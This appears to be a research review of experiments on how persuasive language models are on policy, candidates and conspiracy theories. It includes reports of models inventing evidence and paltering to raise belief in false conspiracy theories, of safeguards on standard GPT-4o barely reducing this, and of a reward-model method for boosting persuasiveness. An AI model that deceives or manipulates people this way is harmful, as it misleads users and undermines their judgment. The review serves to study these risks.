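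The small benefit of 0.43 points also fits one of the explanations that Hackenburg and Margetts offered for their own result, that the best argument for a policy may be much the same for everybody. The benefit suggests that people differ only modestly in which arguments persuade them, at least for the characteristics that the researchers recorded.

### The most persuasive combination

A campaign would choose its model, prompt and training to be persuasive, so the average of 9.4 points understates the effect it could have achieved with the same tools. Reporting only the highest-scoring condition would overstate that effect, as probably happened when Goldstein and colleagues selected the most effective propaganda articles.

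Hackenburg and colleagues split their data so that a combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation that looked persuasive only by chance in one part would have no special advantage in the other. They fitted a random forest, a prediction method that averages many decision trees, to one part and used it to predict how persuasive each combination would be in the other. They then took the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and calculated their actual effect.

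The selected conversations had an effect of 15.9 points, 69% above the average. Among people who had disagreed beforehand, the effect was 26.5 points. (The accepted manuscript gives 26.1, but it also describes the figure as 74.3% higher than 15.2, which gives 26.5.) These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, compared with 5.6 in a typical conversation. If each additional claim added 0.30 points, the extra claims would account for about 5 points of the 6.5-point difference from the average effect.

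The estimate comes from only 500 conversations, so it could be off by perhaps a point or two in either direction. It also covers only the models of spring 2025 and the techniques the researchers tried, so other models or techniques could be more persuasive.

### Candidates instead of issues

Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that advocated for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations lasted three to five rounds of messages. Another experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. According to a Nature Asia press release (2025), participants knew the model would try to persuade them, and the models had instructions to remain truthful.

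The conversations significantly changed which candidate people preferred, and by more than video advertisements usually do. But advertisements usually have a small effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of experiments in which an average advertisement moved vote choice by 0.8 percentage points in the 2020 presidential race. A conversation also takes longer than an advertisement and requires replies, so we can infer little from the comparison about which would win more votes for the same money, or how many voters would agree to have the conversation.

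Arguments about policy persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's character, according to Nature Asia. This fits the British result on the information prompt, although the question and the countries were different. In all three countries, the models that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

The shifts in the American presidential race were smaller than those Hackenburg and colleagues found on issues, probably in large part because people already knew more about the candidates. Suppose, crudely, that a person's opinion is the average of everything they have heard, with each item scored from 0 to 100. Someone who has heard ten things about a planning rule, averaging 40, and then hears ten more that each score 80, moves to 60. Someone who has heard 200 things about Donald Trump, also averaging 40, and then hears ten more that each score 80, moves only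 to about 42, because the new arguments are a much smaller share of what they have heard.

Evidence from ordinary campaigning supports this explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which information persuaded voters more when it was about candidates they knew less well. In the collection of advertising experiments, the average effect in 2020 was 0.8 points in the presidential race and 1.2 points in races below the presidential level, where voters know less about the candidates. In the 2018 midterms, the average in such races was 2.3 points.

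Party loyalty is another likely reason. A Republican who warms to Kamala Harris is moving towards the opposing party, whereas a voter can change her mind about bus fares without doing so. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, people changed their views less when a model argued against their own party. However, the researchers had predicted no difference and their pilot had suggested the opposite, so they want the result replicated before anyone relies on it. A choice of candidate also combines many issues, so a model that persuades someone about a candidate's health policy has dealt with only one of them.

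The experiments also differed. The British list excluded questions about individual people, and it included many policies on which few participants can have had firm opinions. The participants in the election experiments knew what the model was trying to do, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a chatbot had half the effect when people were shown its instructions to persuade. No experiment has yet separated these explanations by having the same people discuss both a candidate and an obscure policy with the same model in the same week.

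### What the instruction adds

All of these models were told to persuade. Many people worry that a chatbot with a political leaning might pass it on to its users in ordinary conversation, even without being told to. Aldahoul and colleagues compared the two cases directly.

They first had 43 models answer questions about American politics, including survey items that a large sample of voters had also answered. For each of four topics (gun control, immigration, policing and taxes), they selected models whose answers leaned furthest to the left or the right. On gun control, for example, the conservative models included Grok 4.3 and the liberal ones included GPT-4o.

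The main analysis covered 1,523 Americans, who each considered one policy proposal on every topic. For each proposal, a computer assigned the participant to one of six conditions. In two of them, the participant talked for three minutes with a conservative-leaning or a liberal-leaning model prompted to argue for its side. In two others, the participant talked with the same kinds of model, prompted only to stay on topic and behave naturally. In the fifth, the participant talked with a model that presented both sides, and in the sixth, the participant had no conversation. Participants then stated whether they supported or opposed the proposal.

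The steered models persuaded people in both directions. Models that argued the conservative side multiplied the odds of a conservative answer by 2.16, and those that argued the liberal side multiplied them by 0.65. The unsteered models had no detectable effect, with an estimate of −0.2 percentage points. Steering added 10.6 percentage points to the movement towards the model's side. These points measure the share of people who chose an answer, so they aren't comparable with the 9.4 points on a rating scale in the British experiments.

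Aldahoul and colleagues also report that the models moved people by 3.5 percentage points on average. That number combines the steered and unsteered conversations, and the researchers ran more of the unsteered ones because a small effect there would be harder to detect. A different balance would have changed the average.

The null result for unsteered models was an odds ratio of 0.98 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.17), where 1 would mean that a conservative-leaning and a liberal-leaning model left people with the same opinions. At the upper end of that interval, each model would move an evenly split group about two percentage points towards its own side. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided that the smallest meaningful effect would be equivalent to almost six points, and they stopped recruiting early when the data made an effect that large very unlikely. The result does not rule out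 an unsteered influence about as large as that of a campaign advertisement.

A further analysis by Aldahoul and colleagues helps explain the null result. A model must choose a side when a survey prompt demands the single word "support" or "oppose", but in conversation it can describe both sides. The researchers gave five newer models 883 political questions that real users had put to ChatGPT, and had three other models judge the replies. The judges classified between 64% and 80% of each model's replies as neutral. These percentages are rough because the judges often disagreed with one another, but they suggest that models don't argue for much of the political leaning in their survey answers when they reply to users.

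The balanced conversation also helps test whether chatting in itself makes people more agreeable, a possibility that a no-contact control cannot rule out. Opinions after a balanced conversation did not differ detectably from opinions after no conversation (odds ratio 1.03, 90% interval 0.84 to 1.27). The interval is too wide to exclude a difference of a few points, but the estimate is not evidence that chatting alone accounts for much of the effect.

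The experiment covers one three-minute conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that people use the same assistant repeatedly, so an influence too small to detect in one conversation could accumulate. It could also fade between conversations, and their design cannot distinguish the two.

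## Experiments that compare models by size, generation and training

In Anthropic's comparison, each new generation of Claude was more persuasive than the last, but the generations differed in more than size. They may also have had different post-training, which shapes how a model responds after it has learned from raw text. If size makes models persuasive, the companies that can afford the largest models will have an advantage. If post-training matters more, a small model could become very persuasive, and an update to an existing chatbot could unintentionally make it more persuasive.

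### Size and the single message

In April and May 2024, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 24 models in an experiment with 25,982 US adults. Twenty-two were open models, which anyone can download and retrain. They ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The researchers trained all 22 to follow instructions on the same 10,000 examples, so that differences in post-training would not be mistaken for effects of size. The other two, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were leading commercial models of the time.

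Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten issues, such as assisted suicide and the electoral college. Participants read one of these 720 messages, a human-written message or nothing, and then rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect rose with the natural logarithm of the model's size:

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(N / N₀)

Here N is the number of parameters and N₀ is the size of an average model in the sample, which the researchers give as 37.9 billion. Doubling a model's size adds 1.26 × ln 2 = 0.87 points, and multiplying it by ten adds 2.9 points, whatever the starting size. The same number of extra parameters therefore adds less to a larger model. Another 63 billion would add 2.9 points to a model with 7 billion, by making it ten times larger, but about 0.24 points to a model with 300 billion.

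Neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages, which the researchers had chosen because they worked well in an earlier experiment.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that making models larger will soon stop making their static messages more persuasive. Under the formula alone, each tenfold increase in size would keep adding 2.9 points, so their argument for a ceiling depends on why the larger models did better. Very small models often write muddled text, go off topic or argue for the wrong side. The researchers gave each message a task completion score from 0 to 3, with one point each for being legible, staying on the issue and arguing the assigned position.

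Models with an average task completion score of 2 or less had no estimated effect on readers, while effects rose steeply between scores of 2.5 and 3. Message length, readability, vocabulary range, and moral and emotional language did not reliably predict persuasion. After the researchers adjusted for task completion, the estimated effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant. The commercial models already had perfect scores, so if task completion explains the effect of size, making them larger could not make them more persuasive.

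This analysis was not part of the preregistered plan, and the researchers say it should be "held lightly". They did not assign size or task completion at random, and the two rose together, so their effects are hard to separate. The score is also crude, because any coherent message on the correct side of the correct issue gets 3 out of 3, however strong its argument is. The result explains well why tiny models fail to persuade, but it is weaker evidence about differences between fluent models.

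### Size in conversation

A 200-word message may also be too short for a large model to use all its abilities. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of scale in conversations, using 17 models with no special training in persuasion. They measured scale by effective compute, an estimate of the number of calculations used to train a model on raw text. It depends on the number of parameters and the amount of text.

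Across all the models, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The gain was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25) among open models that the researchers had post-trained identically. Among models post-trained by their developers, it was 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85), which is not reliably different from zero.

| Model | Compute (10²¹ operations) | Post-training by | Effect (points) |
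|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7 | Researchers | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 168 | Researchers | 5.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1,296 | Researchers | 6.3 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-chat | 1,296 | Developer | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36,450 | Researchers | 8.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | about 2,600 | Developer | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | about 38,000 | Developer | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | about 38,000 | Developer | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 210,000 | Developer | 10.5 |
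| Grok-3 | about 464,000 | Developer | 9.1 |

The table shows some of the models. The figures for the GPT models and Grok-3 are third-party estimates because their developers have not published the real ones.

Size may still make developers' models more persuasive, even though the slope among them was weak. The slope's interval includes 1.59, the slope for all models together. Companies also post-train their models differently, and a smaller model that was post-trained especially well would hide a real benefit of size. However, the slope was significantly lower than the one for the identically trained open models, so a forecast based on those models could be too high for commercial ones.

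The gains from scale may also shrink among the identically trained models. From Qwen1.5-0.5B to Qwen1.5-7B, the effect rose by 4.2 points with 23 times the compute, or about 3.1 points per tenfold increase. From the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to the 405-billion-parameter one, it rose by 0.75 points with about six times the compute, or 1.0 point per tenfold increase. A flexible curve predicted these models' effects somewhat better than a straight line, but the improvement was not significant, so the researchers kept the line. If the flattening is real, the next tenfold increase in compute would add less than 1.83 points.

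### Two versions of GPT-4o

The most striking comparison in the table is between two versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI released one in August 2024 and the other in March 2025, and Hackenburg and colleagues treat them as equal in scale and different only in post-training. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive. The slope for all models gives the increase in compute that would be needed for the same gain:

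3.50 / 1.59 = 2.20 tenfold steps, and 10^2.20 ≈ 160

A developer relying on scale alone would therefore need roughly 160 times the compute, though the 95% interval for the slope gives a range from about 44 to about 1,900 times. The 3.50 points also include conversations with models to which the researchers had added their own persuasion training. The unmodified versions differed by 3.2 points, which corresponds to about 100 times the compute. The calculation also extends the line far beyond the data, since 160 times GPT-4o's estimated compute is about 13 times Grok-3's. Even so, every version of the calculation requires far more compute to match a gain that OpenAI achieved with an update.

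OpenAI has not disclosed exactly what it changed, so the claim that only post-training differed is an assumption. The two versions of Qwen1.5-72B provide a check that doesn't depend on guesses about scale, because they are the same size and were pretrained on the same amount of text. The version with its developer's post-training was 2.4 points more persuasive than the version with the researchers' basic post-training.

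The newer GPT-4o also made more factual claims than the older one, and a smaller share of its claims were accurate. These results do not show which part of post-training caused the difference.

### Training a model to persuade

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared two methods of training models to be more persuasive. They used two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

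The first was to train the Llama models to imitate the persuader in about 9,300 highly persuasive conversations from the researchers' first experiment. The second was to use a reward model, which scores possible replies by how persuasive they are likely to be. The researchers built it by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict a conversation's persuasive outcome from what had been said so far. At each turn of a new conversation, the Llama model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

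Suppose a shopkeeper objects that a congestion charge would drive away her customers. Candidate replies might express sympathy, mention exemptions for deliveries, or cite sales figures from a city that already has a charge. A reward model selects the reply that best matches what worked in earlier conversations, whereas without one the shopkeeper receives whichever reply the persuader happens to generate.

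The reward model added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3, a gain of almost a third. Imitation added 0.26 points, which was not significant, and did not detectably change the benefit of the reward model. Imitation may have failed because a conversation can end in a large shift when the participant is easy to persuade, even if the persuader's messages are ordinary. Copying those messages would teach the model little.

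The preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues reports that the reward model raised the effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 6 points to about 9. This made the Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used an estimated 50 times as much compute. The researchers infer that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

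The experiment supports only part of that inference. The small Llama model wrote the replies, but the reward model that chose between them was a specially trained version of GPT-4o. The system therefore depended on a large commercial model, and it also needed tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants as training data. Someone who wanted to avoid OpenAI would need a different reward model, and the researchers did not test whether a small one would work as well. On the other hand, their reward model only compared replies written under the same prompt, and one that could also switch between techniques might do better.

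The reward model helped commercial models much less. It made no detectable difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third, where it chose from 20 candidate replies. The weighted average gain was 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial post-training makes a model's replies more alike, which would leave little to gain from choosing the best one.

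### Models from four developers

The British experiments ended in May 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared later models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The topics were a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour and letting immigrants who are in the United States illegally pay the lower, in-state rate for college.

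In the first experiment, in August 2025, the chatbots argued against the minimum wage increase or for the lower fees. In the second, in November 2025, they always argued against the participant's own view. The researchers measured each effect in percentage points, as the share of people who took the chatbot's side minus the same share in a control group that had watched an unrelated video or, in some cases, seen a blank page. The effects are therefore not average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale.

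Half of the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and half used the information prompt that had worked best in the British experiments. Averaged over both prompts, Claude had the largest effect in each experiment. In the second, the effects were 18.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. The models' ranking depends on the prompt.

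| Experiment | Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| August 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

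GPT-5 with the plain prompt was about as persuasive as Claude with the information prompt, so a campaign that tested its prompts first would have had little reason to prefer either model. Claude led on average partly because GPT-5 did poorly with the information prompt.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the information prompt helps Claude and Grok and harms GPT. The evidence is stronger for the harm to GPT. GPT-4.1 lost 4.4 percentage points in the first experiment, which is hard to explain by chance, and GPT-5 lost 9.4 in the second. Claude and Grok gained less than one point each in the first experiment, well within the range of chance. Their gains of about three points in the second are also uncertain.

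The result for GPT is surprising because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were most persuasive in Britain with this same prompt. A prompt that suits one generation of a company's models may not suit the next. The choice of topic could also matter, since Chen and colleagues used only two issues, both familiar in American politics, while the British researchers used hundreds.

To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten persuasive strategies. Conversations with more calls to action, such as suggestions to sign a petition, were associated with larger changes of view, and GPT-5 used these unusually often under the plain prompt. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion. The ratings cannot show which strategies changed people's minds, because a chatbot may suggest a petition when the person already seems convinced and may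 argue back more when someone resists.

### Campaign videos

Some participants in the August experiment watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person argued for the lower college fees. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. Participants were randomly assigned to the video or a chatbot, so the difference is good evidence that the chatbots were more persuasive on that issue.

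The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker. A technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers took the video's effect from an earlier study, which had found 9.7 percentage points. Reweighting that study's results to match the new participants lowered the estimate to 5.9, compared with an average of 13.6 for the chatbots. Reweighting can correct for differences in age or party, but not for differences that neither study recorded.

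In the earlier study, a chatbot using Claude 3.5 was no more persuasive than human campaign material. Chen and colleagues see the change as a sign that newer models have become more persuasive than campaign videos. The newer models are probably part of the reason, but the new experiments didn't include Claude 3.5, so its effect under the new conditions is unknown. The chatbot also wrote 614 words in a typical August conversation, several times as many as a person can say in a minute.

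### General capability and persuasion

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 are among the newest models that researchers have tested on people. Hackenburg and colleagues used them, along with three older models, in the experiments that ran from October 2025 to May 2026, and describe Opus 4.6 as consistently the most persuasive. In the first two of those experiments, the models averaged an effect of 13.9 points, compared with 11.8 for the best unmodified model of spring 2025.

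That difference of about two points may be due to how the experiments were designed rather than to better models. Every model in the later experiments used the information prompt, whereas the 11.8-point figure is an average over eight prompts. The later experiments also had longer conversations, and experienced debaters had chosen issues they expected to argue persuasively.

Chen and colleagues' results illustrate how much an experiment's design can matter. They used Grok 4 in both of their experiments, and its effect on the immigration issue was 18.8 percentage points in August and 12.0 in November, when every participant started out opposed to the chatbot's position. Comparing Claude Sonnet 4 in August with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November would therefore measure this change in design as well as the change of model. Each Claude model can instead be compared with Grok in the same experiment.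 On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.2 percentage points to 6.0, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

Estimating persuasion from benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's knowledge, reasoning or coding, would be much cheaper than running experiments with people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) offers some support for this approach. It summarises an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI in which models tried to shift opinions on nine controversial topics, and reports a strong positive correlation between general capability and success at persuasion. The experiments with open models also show such a relationship when the range of models is wide, since models that can barely write a coherent paragraph do badly at both benchmarks and persuasion.

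The relationship is much less useful for comparing highly capable models with each other. Chen and colleagues note that Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, about double the score of an OpenAI model released three months earlier. Yet Grok 4 had the smallest average effect of the four models in their second experiment. In the British experiments, GPT-3.5 was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a newer and larger model.

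A benchmark also gives a model one score, while its persuasive effect depends heavily on its instructions. GPT-5's effect was 20.4 percentage points with one prompt and 11.0 with another, a larger gap than between the best and worst models. Models can also keep improving at mathematics after they have stopped becoming more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) mention that there may be psychological limits to how far a conversation can change someone's views, which no test of the model alone would reveal.

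Measuring a trend would require repeated experiments with the same issues, prompts and type of control group, and at least one old model in every round. The three 2025 experiments suggest that this could work, because the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was tested in all of them and its effect was between 8.4 and 8.6 points each time, even though the list of issues changed.

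## Experiments on belief in conspiracy theories

The models in the political experiments argued mostly about policies and candidates, on which people can reasonably disagree. Researchers have used the same method on conspiracy theories, which explain an event as the work of powerful people plotting in secret. Psychologists had long regarded belief in such theories as unusually resistant to evidence. One common explanation is that a conspiracy theory helps believers feel certain or in control, which gives them a motive to dismiss contrary facts.

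### Answering a believer's own reasons

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to argue people out of conspiracy beliefs had failed because they weren't tailored to each believer. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people who share a theory may rely on different evidence for it. A standard leaflet may not address what convinced either of them, whereas a language model can respond to the reasons each person gives.

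In their first experiment, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each description in one sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The researchers excluded anyone whose rating was below 50. They randomly assigned 60% of the rest to three rounds of conversation in which the model tried to talk them out of the theory, and 40% to a control group that talked with the model about a neutral topic. The debunking model received the participant's description and rating beforehand. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

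Debunking reduced belief by 16.8 points compared with the control group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). The effect was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7) in a second experiment with almost the same procedure, and 11.0 points in a smaller one with less attentive survey-takers. Follow-up surveys showed no significant rebound after two months.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand summarise the results as a fall in belief of about 20% of its starting level. The fall was 21% in the first experiment and 19% in the second, compared with 1% and 3% in the control groups. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory stopped believing it, meaning that they ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

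The conversations also reduced belief in recent, well-known theories, by 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19. Belief in 15 popular conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points on average in the debunking group, although each conversation had concerned only one theory. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who rated their theory as extremely important to their beliefs, and the interval (0.3 to 11.4) is wide enough that the true effect could be substantial or close to zero. The needs account may therefore describe some committed believers well, but it does not describe most of the people in these experiments.

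### Evidence and the identity of the messenger

In the British political experiments, prompts that produced more factual claims also persuaded people more, but nobody varied the claims directly. A follow-up on conspiracy theories, *Just the facts* (2025), came closer to doing so. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested eight versions of the debunking conversation on 1,297 people. Belief still fell when they told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, when they asked participants to debate the AI, when the model was brief, and when it supplied facts without otherwise trying to persuade. Belief did not fall detectably when they told the model to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

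This is better evidence for the importance of facts than a count of claims, because the researchers deliberately withheld facts from some participants. With eight versions, each group probably had fewer than 200 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect from the conversations without counterevidence. The result may also have little bearing on policy debates. Whether NASA faked the Moon landings is a question of fact, so a debunker without facts has hardly any arguments left, whereas someone arguing for a tax can still appeal to fairness.

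The effect also persisted when participants knew the AI's aim. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment, however, the persuasive effect fell by half when participants saw the chatbot's instructions. Those instructions included an order to hide the aim, which may have bothered participants more than the aim itself.

People may also have listened because they were talking to a machine. A believer might expect a human expert to be biased or condescending, and might find it easier to admit doubt to software. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking with an AI and others that it was an "expert". GPT-4o wrote the replies in both cases. Of the 955 participants, 506 described a conspiracy theory and 449 described another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific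 claim.

Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the "expert" and "AI" labels. In their comments afterwards, 45% of the people told they were talking with an expert clearly referred to a human, and 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. More people dropped out of the expert condition (47.5%) than the AI condition (42.7%), but the labels still made no significant difference when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original belief.

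The three researchers who wrote the first debunking study also co-wrote this one, so a test by a separate team is valuable. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and had Claude Sonnet 4 dispute a conspiracy theory they believed about the pandemic. Compared with a chat about the fire service, the conversations reduced belief by 7.9 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI. When the researchers presented the AI as a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, the reduction was 13.8 points.

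Ballot and colleagues had expected belief to fall more with the AI label, but it fell less. They suggest that people are warier of AI on questions about their health, or that they had grown warier of it in general since the experiment by Boissin and colleagues. Another possible explanation is that they excluded 87 people who doubted that the partner was human, and who may also have been harder to persuade. Their statistics imply that about 182 people remained in the group with the human label, and belief in that group fell by about 13 points. If the 87 had not changed their belief at all, the average fall for the whole group would have been about 8.8 points, against 7.1 with the AI label, and the advantage of the human label would have shrunk from 5.9 points to 1.7.

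Neither experiment supports the idea that debunking works only because people trust a machine more than a person. It is less clear whether an AI label makes debunking less effective. Such a label made no significant difference in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues on policy messages.

### Theories about events a few days old

Decades of investigation have produced a large body of evidence against theories about the Kennedy assassination, and much of it is in the text that models learn from. Models have far less evidence to use against a theory about last week's news. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on such theories. The first, with 472 participants, ran 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The second, with 1,042 participants, ran 6 to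 8 days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All participants held conspiratorial views of the event in their experiment.

Debunking lowered belief in the participant's own theory by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with a chat about something else. Compared with a list of the facts then available, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points. The list was the same for everyone and did not contain the model's arguments, so, as with the static messages in the British experiments, the advantage over the list may not have come from the exchange itself.

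Almost nothing was publicly known about the gunman's motives in the Trump case. The model relied less on facts and logic than it did in conversations about older theories, and devoted more of its sentences to urging caution while information was scarce, recommending credible sources and asking questions. This somewhat qualifies the result of *Just the facts*, because a model with little counterevidence can still lower belief by pointing out that the theory also has little evidence. The effect was smaller than the 12 to 17 points in the main 2024 experiments, as one would expect if facts matter, but the participants and topics also differed.

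### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

All of these models argued against claims that were mostly false. If they persuaded people because the evidence supported them, they should be much less persuasive when they argue for a conspiracy theory. The January 2026 study by Costello and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,724 Americans. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, July 2026) revised some of the estimates and added a fourth experiment with newer models.

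The researchers asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to give reasons for both belief and doubt. Believers and sceptics would have been harder to compare because they differ in much more than their opinion of one theory. GPT-4o checked that each description expressed real uncertainty, and only people who rated the theory between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued against the theory or one that argued for it ("bunking", in the researchers' term). An automated fact-check classified 91% of the chosen theories as false and 2% as true.

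In the first two experiments, the prompt told the model to make the most compelling case it could, argue like a confident expert and invent evidence if that would help. The prompts for arguing for and against a conspiracy theory were otherwise identical. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards, the training that makes a model decline harmful requests. The second used the standard public version. In the third, the standard model had to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

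| GPT-4o version | Participants | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, accurate arguments only | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The table uses the revised version's figures for the average change in belief, in points. The January version reported a rise of 13.7 points without safeguards. Under the accuracy instruction, it reported a rise of 4.83 points and a fall of 11.2 points.

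OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. The standard model tried to argue for the theory in 97% of conversations, the same share as the model without safeguards, and it did not raise belief significantly less. Anyone with access to the standard model and a suitable prompt could therefore have had nearly the same effect in this setting.

Participants in the first experiment also tended to prefer the model that argued for their theory. They rated its arguments as stronger and more collaborative, and said it gave them more new information. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 on a seven-point scale among people who talked with this model, and by 0.37 among those who talked with the debunking model. Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the model arguing for the theory was encouraging a suspicion they already had, while the debunking model was challenging it. This preference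 may not be general, because participants rated the debunking model higher when the researchers pooled all four experiments and kept only conversations in which the model argued its assigned side.

### An instruction to use only accurate arguments

The accuracy instruction did change what the model claimed. When the standard model argued for a theory with permission to invent evidence, the automated fact-check rated 22.8% of its supporting claims as false. With the accuracy instruction, this fell to 5.9%. When the model argued against a theory, the share was 4.5% without the instruction and 4.0% with it.

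The rise in belief shrank from 11.9 points to 4.6, partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these and found that the model had often started giving accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in such conversations, about as much as in ordinary debunking.

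In the other 85.2%, the model argued for the theory as instructed, but its arguments were weaker. The rise in belief was 64% of the rise with the unrestricted standard model, or about 7.6 points. The two groups together roughly reproduce the overall result:

0.852 × 7.6 + 0.148 × (−14.4) ≈ 4.3 points

If the model had always argued its assigned side with the same success, belief would have risen by 7.6 points instead of 11.9. Weaker arguments account for about 4.3 points of the reduction, and the model's failure to always argue its assigned side accounts for about 3 more. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to that failure, but by their own figures, weaker arguments account for more of it.

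This division is approximate because the researchers did not choose the conversations in which the model complied. The model may have complied more often when the theory had some real evidence behind it. Those theories would also be easier to defend, so the 7.6 points may overstate what accurate arguments could achieve for a typical theory.

The comparison between experiments also has weaknesses. The researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment, and the average age was 59 in the one with the unrestricted standard model and 48 in the one with the accuracy instruction. Age did not reliably predict susceptibility in a later analysis, so the age gap probably explains little of the difference in results. The January version of the paper described all three experiments as preregistered, but the revised version says that the researchers did not register the accuracy experiment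 separately and labels its results exploratory. The researchers had reused the previous experiment's registered design and main analysis, which limits how much they could have adjusted the analysis to suit the results.

### Misleading people with true statements

Even with the accuracy instruction, belief in mostly false theories rose by 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues think the model was paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true. To suggest that the Moon landings were faked, for example, a model could correctly state that NASA no longer has the original telemetry tapes of Apollo 11 and leave out that good recordings of the broadcast survive.

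Some false claims remained, so paltering may not explain the whole rise in belief. The model made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and 5.9% of them were false, so roughly half of the conversations would contain a false claim. The researchers therefore looked at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims in each experiment. In that quarter, belief rose by 5.1 points in the accuracy experiment, and by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the two experiments in which the model could invent evidence.

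A model does not need many falsehoods to raise belief in a conspiracy theory. The comparison does not rule out that falsehoods help, because the accurate conversations may have been about theories with more true evidence for them. A better test would randomly assign people to read the same argument with or without its false claims.

### Correcting the false claims

For ethical reasons, the researchers debriefed everyone who had heard the case for a theory, to correct any beliefs the model had encouraged. These participants read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They then talked with a second copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it.

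After the model without safeguards had raised belief, the correction lowered it by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it started. With the standard model, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the start. Most people's beliefs changed much less than in one conversation that the researchers reproduce, where a participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 and then fell to 10 after the correction.

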